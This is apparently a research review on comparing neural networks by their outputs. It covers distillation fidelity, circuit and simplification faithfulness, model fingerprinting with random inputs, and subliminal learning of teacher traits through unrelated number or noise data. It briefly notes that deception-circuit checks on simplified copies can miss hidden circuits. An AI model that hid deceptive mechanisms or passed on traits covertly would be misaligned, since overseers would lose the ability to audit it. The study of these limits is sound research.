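Before Biswas and colleagues fitted the copies' output layers, which were still random, the copies agreed with the originals on 0% to 25% of evaluation inputs. This gives a rough floor for agreement on the cluster networks, but the floor on noise could be quite different. A better baseline would be a network trained independently on the same task and run on the same noise. Without one, the noise scores show that the match on the clusters doesn't extend to noise, but they don't show how much of the originals' behaviour on noise the copies reproduced.

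On CIFAR-10 evaluation photographs, the ReLU original was right 51.8% of the time and its reconstructed copy 46.6%. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, they would give the same answer on about 27% of the photographs. They gave the same answer on 56.4%, so the copy had reproduced much more of the original's behaviour than its accuracy, unless the same photographs were hard for both networks to classify.

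### Recovered weights and matching answers

This method works partly from weights, but recovering a larger share of them did not always come with a closer match. For each hidden neuron, Biswas and colleagues tried to recover the direction of its incoming weights, meaning their proportions, ignoring overall size and sign. The copy of the 256-neuron ReLU network had only 139 of 256 directions but agreed with the original on 100% of the evaluation inputs. The copy of the leaky CIFAR-10 network had 807 of 832 directions, or 97%, but agreed with the original on only 58% of photographs.

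A neuron's direction does not determine its sign. In the two-pixel network, the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is on when the left pixel is brighter, but with its sign reversed it becomes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is on when the right pixel is brighter. In the CIFAR-10 copy, about 54% of the recovered signs were right (averaged over the layers), hardly better than guessing. The biases and the output layer also have to be found another way.

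On the clusters, fitting the output layer compensated for most of what the copies lacked. For the 256-neuron ReLU network, this single step raised agreement from 14% to 100%. The clusters are so easy to separate that many sets of hidden neurons other than the original's can also separate them. In another experiment, the procedure estimated the signs without reading the originals' weights. It got 46% of them right, but the finished copies still agreed with the originals on an average of 99.7% of inputs.

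These results don't show what an outsider could do, because the procedure used the original's gradients, hidden activations and weights, while the intended attacker sees only its top answers. For the leaky networks, the procedure also compared candidate directions with the true ones before accepting them, so the figure of 807 depends on knowing the true directions. The distilled copies had help too, at least in a later set of 48 runs, where they started from the original's biases and output layer. This help makes the study a poor guide to which method is better. The reconstructed copies still disagreed with the originals on noise, despite the help they had.

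### Why distilled students don't match their teachers

A distilled student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of the true labels. Developers often soften these probabilities by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Logits of 4 and 0 give probabilities of 98% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but 73% and 27% at a temperature of 4. Softening makes it easier for the student to learn how the teacher ranks the less likely classes.

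Stanton and colleagues trained a student that matched its teacher on over 99% of test images of MNIST digits. They also tried a harder task, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images. The teacher was a ResNet-56, an image classifier with 56 layers. The student had the same architecture, so in principle it could have copied the teacher perfectly by ending up with the same weights. But it agreed with the teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the distillation data. With little extra data, the student was more accurate than the teacher, which can only happen if the student fails to copy some of the teacher's mistakes.

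They considered two explanations for why a student differs from its teacher on test images. The distillation data might be wrong or insufficient, so that a student could match the teacher on all of it without matching on the test images. Or the optimisation might fail, so that the student doesn't match the teacher even on the distillation data. Measuring agreement on both the distillation data and the test data distinguishes between these explanations.

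To test the first explanation, Stanton and colleagues distilled a group of five ResNet-56 networks, with their averaged probabilities as the teacher, using many ways of altering the training images. The best gave 86% agreement on test images, compared with 84.5% for ordinary cropping and flipping at the same temperature. They also trained the teacher on one half of the training images and distilled on the other half. This gave slightly higher fidelity than reusing the teacher's own images, but even using both halves gave only about 85%. They concluded that the choice of data was not the main obstacle.

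Even 85% overstates how much the students had copied. Students of a second, independently trained teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the first teacher's own students did. Much of the agreement therefore came from the networks being good at the same task.

ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the distillation data when the only augmentation was ordinary cropping and flipping. The optimisation had worked here, and the remaining disagreement on test images came from the limits of the data. Agreement on the distillation data fell to 95% when the 50,000 synthetic images were added. It fell to 60% when rotation, vertical flipping and colour changes were combined and the teacher was a single network. Yet this last recipe gave better agreement on test images than some recipes the student had fitted more closely. More varied data do more to determine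 what function the student should learn, but make that function harder to learn.

For a smaller network, ResNet-20, the student failed to match its teacher even with ordinary cropping and flipping. It agreed with the teacher on 79% of the distillation images after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. Switching to the Adam optimiser made the match worse.

Stanton and colleagues then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mix, training ended in a poor solution. At 37.5%, the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. Training could therefore find a matching solution from nearby, but not from an ordinary random start. Giving the student the same random starting weights as the teacher made almost no difference. Agreement on test images was 77.1% with them and 77.2% without.

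### How the amount of data changes distillation

In these experiments, closer copying didn't reliably make the student more accurate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer connection when the student had less data than the teacher. The researchers trained pairs of students on the same images, one on the teacher's probabilities and the other on the true labels.

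| Share of the teacher's CIFAR-100 data | Accuracy with true labels | Accuracy with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

Lanzillotta and colleagues also measured, for each pair, how much more often the distilled student agreed with the teacher on test images than the other student did. This controls for the agreement that any student trained on the same images would show. Across datasets and amounts of data, the students that gained more agreement also gained more accuracy. Fidelity always fell short of 100%, as in the earlier study, but most of the benefit of distillation accompanied closer copying.

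The teacher's full probabilities seem to matter here. Replacing them with the teacher's top answers reduced the gains, especially when data were scarce. Softening the true labels without a teacher, by the same amount for every wrong class, improved accuracy by only 0.4 points with 10% of the data.

The two studies are compatible, because a student with a tenth of the teacher's data has much more to gain from copying the teacher than a student with all of it. A student with all the data can learn the task well on its own, so copying the teacher more closely mainly means copying its mistakes. However, a correlation can't prove that copying causes the gain, and both studies measured fidelity on ordinary test images. A student that agreed with its teacher on 85% of those images could agree on a much smaller share of images from a new camera.

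### Simplified models that fail on new structures

Researchers also copy networks to understand them. They replace part of a network with something simpler, study the simpler version, and hope that what they learn applies to the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether this holds for inputs unlike the training data.

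They trained small language models on sequences of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The task was to predict a closing bracket whose partner came at least 10 positions earlier. This requires attention, which language models use to combine information from earlier positions. Each position has a list of numbers called a query, each earlier position has a list called a key, and the positions whose keys best match the query contribute most.

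Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most over 1,000 training sequences. With four directions, the simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. The predictions differed considerably on sequences with new patterns. The originals were still almost perfect on those sequences, so the errors came from the simplification. Someone who studied only the simplified models would have underestimated how well the originals generalise.

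A different simplification led to the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues made the model use only the best-matching position instead of a weighted mixture of positions. This version matched the original closely on both familiar and new patterns. On sequences with deeper nesting than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified version was slightly more accurate.

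Variance offers a simple explanation of the first result. Suppose a network adds two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*, and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. In the training data, both vary around zero along independent bell curves, *a* with a standard deviation of 10 and *b* with a standard deviation of 1. A simplified network that keeps only *a* preserves 99% of the variance and gives the same answer as the original 96.8% of the time. If *b* has a standard deviation of 10 in new data, agreement falls to 75%, because *b*, which hardly affected the original network's answers on the training data, now affects them as much as *a* does.

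Friedman and colleagues suggest that something like this happened with the brackets. The strongest directions seemed to encode coarse facts, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but the original networks needed finer distinctions to handle new patterns. Including unfamiliar inputs when choosing the directions might help, but it wouldn't always be enough, because a feature can be weak in the network's activity and still be important.

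Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat larger models trained only on Java to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models agreed with the original consistently more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was especially large for names that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on those names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

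All these models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying many at once could widen the gaps.

### Circuits found on one set of prompts

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers identify as responsible for some behaviour. They find it by running the network on a set of prompts, and they check it by disabling the rest of the network. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a circuit's faithfulness relative to a stated distribution of prompts and a stated tolerance. It adds that a circuit that is faithful on that distribution is also faithful on any subset of those prompts. This holds if the tolerance applies to each prompt separately, but if it applies to an average, a circuit could fail on every prompt in a group that makes up 1% of the total and still score 99%.

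Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits work on other versions of the same task. They measured how far the correct answer's logit is ahead of a contrasting answer's, and defined faithfulness as

(lead with the circuit − lead with nothing) / (lead with the full network − lead with nothing)

If the full network has a lead of 4, the circuit alone has a lead of 3, and disabling everything leaves no lead, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

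One task gave a language model a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asked what a particular box contained. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, a circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task versions across four tasks and three models. They counted a transfer as successful if a circuit found on one version did about as well on the other as that version's own circuit. The circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in only one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. The results depended on the task, and circuits for completing a repeated sequence always transferred in both directions.

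Using a broader set of prompts can hide the problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the questions about boxes, they found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the mixed circuit's connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits, so it would be wrong to describe it as a single mechanism, even though it was faithful on both tasks.

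In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which changing the inputs mattered much less than the differences between the resulting circuits suggested. They used a copying task in which the model should continue a prompt like "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They drew the tokens from four bands, from rare to common, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits from different bands contained different connections but also worked on the other bands, so the differences don't necessarily mean that the models process rare and common tokens differently. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

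They also trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, to check that their method could detect real differences. In these networks, the circuits differed in what they did as well as in their connections.

One study replaced common tokens with rare ones, which doesn't change what a model has to compute to copy them. The other changed the position of the item to be found in a list, and finding the eighth item may require different steps from finding the first. Researchers therefore have to run a circuit on inputs with each kind of change to learn how far it generalizes, because comparing connections is not enough to show this.

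The method of checking a circuit can also inflate its score. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even connections that aren't part of the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections.

Accuracy can also mislead when a circuit scores higher than the network it came from. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits that stay stable when the data change. It uses ImageNet to find the circuits, then tests them on shifted images. On ImageNet itself, the circuits reached 95% accuracy, compared with 78% for the full network. If both figures refer to the same images, circuit and network must disagree on at least 17% of them. Such a circuit may be a useful classifier, but its accuracy does not measure how well it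 reproduces the network.

### Features and pieces of weights

Sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into separate features, have a similar weakness. Researchers often train a simple classifier on these features to detect some property of a text. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that such classifiers do worse on off-distribution text than classifiers trained on the model's raw activity. Changing the autoencoder's training narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Some of the information needed to classify unfamiliar text was therefore present in the model's raw activity but harder to recover from the autoencoder's features.

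Another approach is to divide up the weights themselves. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 active pieces. They wanted only a few pieces to matter for any one token, and the output to stay nearly unchanged when any combination of the others was removed. On average, 205 pieces mattered for each token.

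The original network's cross-entropy loss on held-out text was 2.71. With all the pieces in place, the copy's loss was 2.72, and with only the pieces judged relevant to each token, it was 2.94. The original had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the increase from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it looks.

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly irrelevant pieces to remove. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so the model's predictions had become completely different. The search resembles an adversarial attack, except that it varies the pieces rather than the text. A decomposition that does well under random removals can still fail badly under the most damaging ones.

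They use a deliberately useless decomposition to explain why they want such a strict test. For every training input, we could invent a separate piece that produces exactly the original network's output on that input, and declare all the other pieces irrelevant to it. This would reproduce the original perfectly on the training data, but it would be only a lookup table, and we would learn nothing from it about how the network computes its answers or what it does with a new input.

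### Whether an explanation has to cover every input

A natural reply to these failures is that an explanation only needs to cover the inputs it claims to cover. The circuit for questions about the first item in a list may explain well how the model answers them, even if it fails on questions about the eighth.

Bushnaq and colleagues make a version of this argument. They think a decomposition is good enough if it is unlikely to fail for the removals researchers want to perform and the inputs they care about. Requiring it to survive every possible removal of pieces could rule out short, useful descriptions because of extremely rare exceptions. They also suggest decomposing a model on a chosen subset of the data, which would take less compute and make the limited scope explicit.

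The reply is right that an explanation doesn't have to cover static or random tokens unless someone claims that it does, which fits the definition of a circuit as faithful on a stated distribution. But this argument applies only to explanations with a stated scope, and researchers often leave out the scope when they describe their results. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that earlier papers refer to "the" circuit for a task, as if there were only one. Rai and colleagues' results show that even naming the task can leave the scope too broad.

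Scope is also hard to judge in advance. Friedman and colleagues draw a parallel with the study of the retina, where researchers long used simple bars and grids as test images. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Experiments with bars and grids alone could not have revealed what those neurons do, or shown that anything was missing.

The reply is weakest when an explanation is meant to predict what a model will do in new situations, as explanations often are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, gives the example of a safety check that looks for circuits involved in deception. If researchers search a simplified copy and find none, they have learned only that the copy contains no such circuit that their method could detect. The original could still contain one that the simplification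 removed, or one that is active only on inputs not used to make the copy.

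## What random and unrelated inputs reveal

Many of the reconstructed classifiers matched the originals on every ordinary input but disagreed with them on a large share of noise images. A network's outputs on noise do carry information, since researchers have used noise to recognise related networks and to pass a skill from one network to another. However, it is often unclear what a match on noise measures.

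### Recognising similar classifiers from random inputs

Someone investigating a stolen model may not have its test data, or even know what the model does. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes (2023), in *Black Boxes, White Noise*, therefore tested whether random inputs can show that two classifiers do the same job. They collected 56,355 classifiers from GitHub and trained their own reference classifiers on five well-known datasets: handwritten digits, digits with reversed colours, clothing, measurements of irises, and sonar signals. They compared each reference classifier with the GitHub classifiers that had compatible inputs and outputs.

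To determine the correct answer for each pair, they measured the GitHub classifier's accuracy on the reference's test data. They counted the two as doing the same job if accuracy was above 65% and different jobs if it was below 50%, and left out the 16 cases in between.

They then gave both classifiers 20,000 random inputs made of numbers between −1 and 1. To measure how closely the outputs rose and fell together, they ranked the inputs for each class by the probability that each classifier gave that class, and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. They averaged it over the classes and called two classifiers similar if the average was at least 0.2.

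Rank correlation can distinguish networks that share a default answer. Suppose two digit classifiers both label three noise images "5", so their agreement is 100%. The first gives "5" probabilities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 on the three images. If the second gives 0.60, 0.62 and 0.70, the rank correlation for "5" is 1, but if it gives 0.70, 0.62 and 0.60, the correlation is −1. One of the digit classifiers in the study answered "5" far more often than anything else on random inputs. Before Farmahinifarahani and Lopes could use agreement as a score, they had to build a balanced set of random inputs, on which the reference gave each answer equally often.

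Rank correlation correctly classified 94% of about 1,000 pairs of networks. Agreement on balanced inputs correctly classified only 76%, mainly because it left 231 pairs undecided. Always answering "similar" would have been right for about 60% of the pairs, because that is the share in which both networks did the same job.

Over a third of the pairs involved iris classifiers, which take only four numbers as input, so success on those pairs is weak evidence that the method works for images. But rank correlation was also right for 95 of 99 pairs of digit classifiers with the same input shape, and for all 97 pairs that matched the clothing classifier with a network of the same input shape.

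Rank correlation failed when the reference was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights across the whole image. All but one of the classifiers compared with it had a different kind of architecture. Rank correlation found no matches, and its 59 correct verdicts out of 100 were all for pairs that performed different tasks. These comparisons account for 38 of the 43 matches it wrongly rejected in the whole study. Agreement on balanced inputs found 12 matches in the same comparisons, so the outputs on noise contained some evidence of the common task.

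Classifiers on GitHub may also share code or even weights, which would make matches easier to find. In a separate group of 56 classifiers, five matched a facial-emotion classifier exactly, which suggests that some were copies.

### The same weights in two frameworks

Random inputs work best for checking that two programs apply the same weights in the same way. In *Towards Migrating Neural Network Implementations*, Daoudi, Alfonso and Cabot (2025) converted the code of five neural networks between the frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow. They gave both versions of each network the same random weights and compared their outputs on random inputs, repeating the test 100 times. No output differed by more than 5.96 × 10⁻⁸. This is 2⁻²⁴, the gap between neighbouring numbers just below 1 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could explain the difference.

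A conversion mistake, such as confusing an image's height with its colour channels, would change the output for almost any input, so a few random inputs should reveal it. The networks were also untrained, so they had no training distribution that would make photographs better test inputs than noise. The check could still miss a difference limited to rare inputs, such as the one caused by the extra neuron in the two-pixel network, which switches on only for impossible brightnesses.

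When Daoudi and colleagues trained the two versions separately, the versions differed in accuracy by up to 2.2 percentage points. The code was still equivalent, but the weights were no longer the same.

### Random tokens and related language models

A fingerprint is a measurement that identifies the model another model was derived from. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) bases its fingerprint on a model's internal activity instead of its outputs. In each model, the method finds 64 groups of neurons that tend to be active together, and tracks each group's average activity from token to token. It then computes the rank correlation between the activity of every pair of groups, one from each model, averages each pair's correlation over the texts, and reports the highest average.

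Liu and colleagues compared Llama 2's chat version with Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on a further 700 billion tokens. The score was 0.87 on encyclopedia text and 0.74 on random tokens, but only 0.44 on meaningful sentences of about ten tokens, so input length seems to have mattered more than meaning. On encyclopedia text, two models with Llama 2's architecture but trained from scratch on other data scored 0.21 and 0.30 against it, so shared ancestry raised the score much more than shared architecture did.

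The evidence from random tokens is weaker because Liu and colleagues tested only this one related pair on them. The score is the highest of 4,096 correlations, so even unrelated models could score well above zero. The models' activity still matched on meaningless input, but without an unrelated pair for comparison, this doesn't show that random tokens can distinguish related models from unrelated ones.

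### Learning to read digits from noise

Alex Cloud and co-authors reported in 2025 that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from data unrelated to those traits, and called this subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a language model that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also comes to prefer owls. They showed the same effect in a small digit classifier, where it is easier to analyse.

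Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the digit experiment with 100 seeds. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and 13 logits, ten for the digits and three extra ones that stand for nothing. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the teacher on MNIST digits, using only the ten digit logits in the loss.
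2. Give the student the teacher's original starting weights, and train it to match the teacher's three extra logits on 60,000 images of random noise.
3. Test the student's ten digit logits on real digits.

The student trained without digit images, labels or the teacher's digit logits, but it classified 55% of test digits correctly on average. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across seeds, and chance is about 10%. The teacher's extra logits carry information about digits because they depend on the same hidden layers as its digit logits, and learning to classify digits changed those layers.

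Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, confirmed that the skill passes through the hidden layers. In their smaller network, the student reached 75.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 8.4% when they froze the hidden layer and trained only the weights of the extra outputs, and 73.1% when they froze those weights and trained only the hidden layer. The student also learned better when it copied the teacher on noise images than on real digits. They attribute this to noise exciting more directions in the hidden layer, while digits leave some of the teacher's changes there undetected.

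### The argument from shared starting weights

Let θ₀ be the starting weights that the teacher and student share, and Δ the change that training makes to the teacher's weights. If Δ is small, the teacher's extra logits on a noise image *x* differ from the student's by approximately J(x)Δ, where J(x) records how much each extra logit changes when each weight changes. If the loss is half the squared difference, the student's first step is

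step = η × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step goes the same way as the teacher's change, we take the dot product of the two:

Δ · step = η × average of |J(x)Δ|²

An average of squares can't be negative, so the student's first step either goes partly in the teacher's direction or is at right angles to it. If the teacher's change Δ was a single step of gradient descent on the digit loss, it points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. To first order, the student's step then also lowers the digit loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever images the student trains on.

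Suppose a network has two adjustable weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its digit score is a + b and its extra output is *a*. Training increases both of the teacher's weights to 0.1, which raises its digit score to 0.2 and its extra output to 0.1. A student that starts out identical to the teacher can match the extra output by increasing *a* to 0.1. This also raises its digit score to 0.1, half of the teacher's. But in a student with different random connections, the digit score might be b − a. Matching the teacher's extra output would then lower the student's digit score to −0.1.

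The argument covers only the first of many training steps, so Kitkana and Arora compared two gradients throughout the student's training, one for matching the extra logits and one for reading digits. The gradients pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps, but the average cosine between them was only 0.0075, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

To test whether such a slight alignment was responsible, the researchers removed the part of each update that would have helped with digits. The student's accuracy fell from 55% to 10%. It still matched the teacher's extra logits on noise as well as before, so matching those outputs didn't guarantee that it had learned the teacher's skill.

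Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tested the argument by predicting how accurate each student would become. Before training each student, he measured the cosine between its first update and the teacher's total change in weights. In the digit experiment, this cosine had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the students' later accuracy.

### Whether teacher and student need the same start

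The digit experiments seem to show that the student needs the same starting weights as its teacher. When Li and colleagues gave the student different starting weights, its accuracy fell from 75.2% to 9.5%. Early evidence from language models also suggested that a shared start is essential. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and co-authors found the preference for owls did not pass between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

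When a teacher and a student model start from the same base model, the student can learn much more than a preference. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher language model to predict the outputs of a small random network. They then trained the student, a copy of the original model, on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text with all digits removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear fit. When the student trained on the teacher's chosen words instead of its probabilities, it learned the format of the answers but nothing about their values.

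Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the teacher and student must start from the same weights for a preference to transfer, because the link between an animal and a list of numbers is an accident of one model's weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the altered model as both teacher and student. This made the transfer of animal preferences 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. The result supports the idea that accidental links carry preferences, but it can't show that shared starting weights are necessary, because every student started from the same weights as its teacher.

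In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found that, even for digits, transfer depends on compatible output heads and does not require closely matched starting weights. The heads are the final weights that turn hidden activity into digit logits and extra logits. This finding need not contradict the failures with a different start, because redrawing all of a network's starting weights also changes its heads.

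The broadest evidence against the requirement comes from *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026). They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on number sequences the teachers wrote. For each student, they also trained a control on numbers from a model without the preference. They used language models from the Pythia and OLMo families, and varied what teacher and student had in common. They had to retrain two models to isolate the effect of starting weights, because the published Pythia models meant to differ in their starting weights turned out to have the same ones.

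The table shows the share of students that ended with a higher probability for the animal than every control did, and those students' median gain in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
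| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same start, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different start, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, more students beat all the controls than chance would explain. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but it was much stronger within one model. Sharing the start helped more than sharing the data order in Pythia, but slightly less than sharing the training text in OLMo. The gains for different models are also overestimates, because they exclude students that didn't beat every control. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between models often followed long training that made the student worse at ordinary text.

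Tang and colleagues also found that the numbers' frequencies can carry a preference. They took sequences written by a model without the preference and replaced each number with a random one, drawn according to how often the teacher with the preference used it as a first number. When teacher and student were the same model, training on these sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. So part of the signal was a simple statistical pattern, which another model might also pick up.

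In a second set of experiments, the student wrote continuations of ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. However, the teacher assigns probabilities to the animals' names even when the text doesn't mention animals. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing the names eliminated almost all transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Some of this transfer between models therefore came from data that were related to the preference through those names.

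Transfer also depends on the content of the prompts. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes transfer as most consistent within one model, but cites work in which it also occurred across models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Text on many subjects gives a teacher more ways to express a preference that any reader of the language could recognise. Number sequences and noise images offer far fewer, so transfer through them depends more on what the two networks already have in common.

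### What agreement on noise measures

Two networks might give matching outputs on noise because they have the same weights, descend from the same model, learned from the same data, do the same task or just have similar architectures. To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary one factor at a time.

Farmahinifarahani and Lopes compared each of a set of small classifiers with a reference network. The reference had two fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, and was trained on ordinary MNIST digits.

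| How the other classifier differed | Verdict of rank correlation on noise |
|---|---|
| Only trained separately | similar, with the highest score |
| Trained on half of the digits | similar |
| Four layers instead of two | similar |
| Convolutional | different |
| Trained on digits with reversed colours | different |
| Trained on clothing | different |

In these experiments, networks seem to have needed both a similar architecture and similar training images to match on noise. They did not need identical weights, since separately trained classifiers scored highest. Sharing a task was not enough, because the convolutional network read 99% of the same test digits correctly but still counted as different. The network trained on reversed colours also reads digits, but it got only 1.7% of ordinary ones right, so it was fair to call its function different. The classifier trained on half of the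 digits shared all of its training images with the reference, so the comparison doesn't show whether two networks with no images in common would also match.

These experiments also don't isolate the effect of shared initial weights. Two linear models trained from the same initial weights will give the same output on an input orthogonal to both of their datasets, even if they learned unrelated tasks. In the earlier two-weight example, the run that gave 0.4 for the input (1, −1) would still give 0.4 if the target for its only training example were 5 instead of 1. Weight decay would gradually remove this effect of the initial weights, but without it, a match far from the data can be evidence that two models started from the same weights without being evidence that they learned the same task.

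A direct test would train pairs of networks with every combination of same or different starting weights, data, architecture and task, then compare their outputs on noise. It would also compare them before training, to show how much of the match was already there. Tang and colleagues varied several of these factors separately, but they measured how well a preference passed between models. Two models could match closely on random tokens even if preferences pass poorly between them.

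## How to choose the inputs for a comparison

Two networks can match on noise for several unrelated reasons, so such a match is weak evidence about how they treat ordinary inputs. Other kinds of probe inputs also have weaknesses. The table lists five kinds and the question each one suits.

| Probe inputs | Question they suit | What agreement supports | What disagreement supports | How the result can mislead |
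|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Do the networks match on ordinary inputs? | Differences are rare on inputs from this source | The networks will differ in ordinary use | Accurate networks agree on easy inputs even if they are unrelated |
| Naturally shifted data, such as photographs from a new camera | Does the match survive a change we expect? | The match extends to this change | The match depends on the original source | One shift is a poor guide to another, and harder inputs cause disagreement by themselves |
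| Noise | Do the networks share weights or ancestry? | They share weights, data or architecture, but it is unclear which | The match doesn't extend to the whole input space | Shared default answers look like a match, and differences may never matter in use |
| Inputs near a decision boundary | Has anything changed? | Any change is very small | Something changed, perhaps only slightly | Disagreement is far more common than in ordinary use |
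| Inputs found by searching for disagreement | Where do the networks differ, and which one is right? | Little, unless the search reliably finds known differences | At least one network is wrong there, if the input has a correct answer | A search nearly always succeeds, and it gives no rate |

### Searching for disagreement

Random sampling is a slow way to find differences between accurate networks. If two networks disagree on 0.05% of inputs, a tester needs about 2,000 draws on average to find one disagreement. The tester can instead construct inputs on which the networks differ.

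Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, developed this idea for formulas that predict human perception. In their simplest example, two formulas predict how strongly a bright square stands out from a darker background. The first uses the difference in brightness, and the second divides that difference by the brightness of the background. Suppose brightness ranges from 1 to 100, and we start with a square of 20 on a background of 10. We can keep the difference at 10 by changing to a square of 11 on a background of 1, or to a square of 100 on a background of 90. The first formula gives these two pictures equal contrast, while the second gives them 10 and 0.11. If people can easily see that one square stands out more, the first formula is wrong. We can then test the second formula by keeping its value at 1, using a square of 2 on a background of 1 and a square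 of 100 on a background of 50. The first formula gives these pictures contrasts of 1 and 50.

Wang and Simoncelli used the same procedure on two measures of image quality. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between a damaged image's pixels and the original's, and the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. They added ten levels of noise to each of ten photographs, then made two pairs of images from each of the 100 noisy images. The first pair had equal squared error, but one image had the highest SSIM they could find and the other had the lowest. The second pair had equal SSIM and the lowest and highest squared error they could find. Five people, one of them an author, picked the better-looking image in each of the 200 pairs.

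With little noise, nobody could tell the images in either kind of pair apart. With more noise, people distinguished the pairs with equal squared error much more easily than the pairs with equal SSIM, so SSIM was the better measure. However, some pairs with equal SSIM also looked clearly different.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, extended the approach to neural networks that recognise images. A controversial stimulus is an image to which two networks give clearly different answers. To find one that network A reads as a 7 and network B reads as a 3, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels to increase the score

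min{ A("7"), 1 − A("3"), B("3"), 1 − B("7") }

where A("7") is the probability that A gives to the presence of a 7. These networks rate each digit separately, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. If A gives 0.9 to "7" and 0.05 to "3", while B gives 0.1 to "7" and 0.8 to "3", the score is the smallest of 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, which is 0.8. Golan and colleagues counted an image as controversial at 0.75 or above.

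They made such images for all 36 pairs of nine MNIST classifiers. Thirty people then rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test digits for how likely each image was to contain each digit. When both networks were ordinary classifiers, the images mostly looked like no digit at all, so both networks were wrong. The classifier that best matched people's ratings was a generative one, which learns how images of each digit vary instead of learning only to tell the digits apart.

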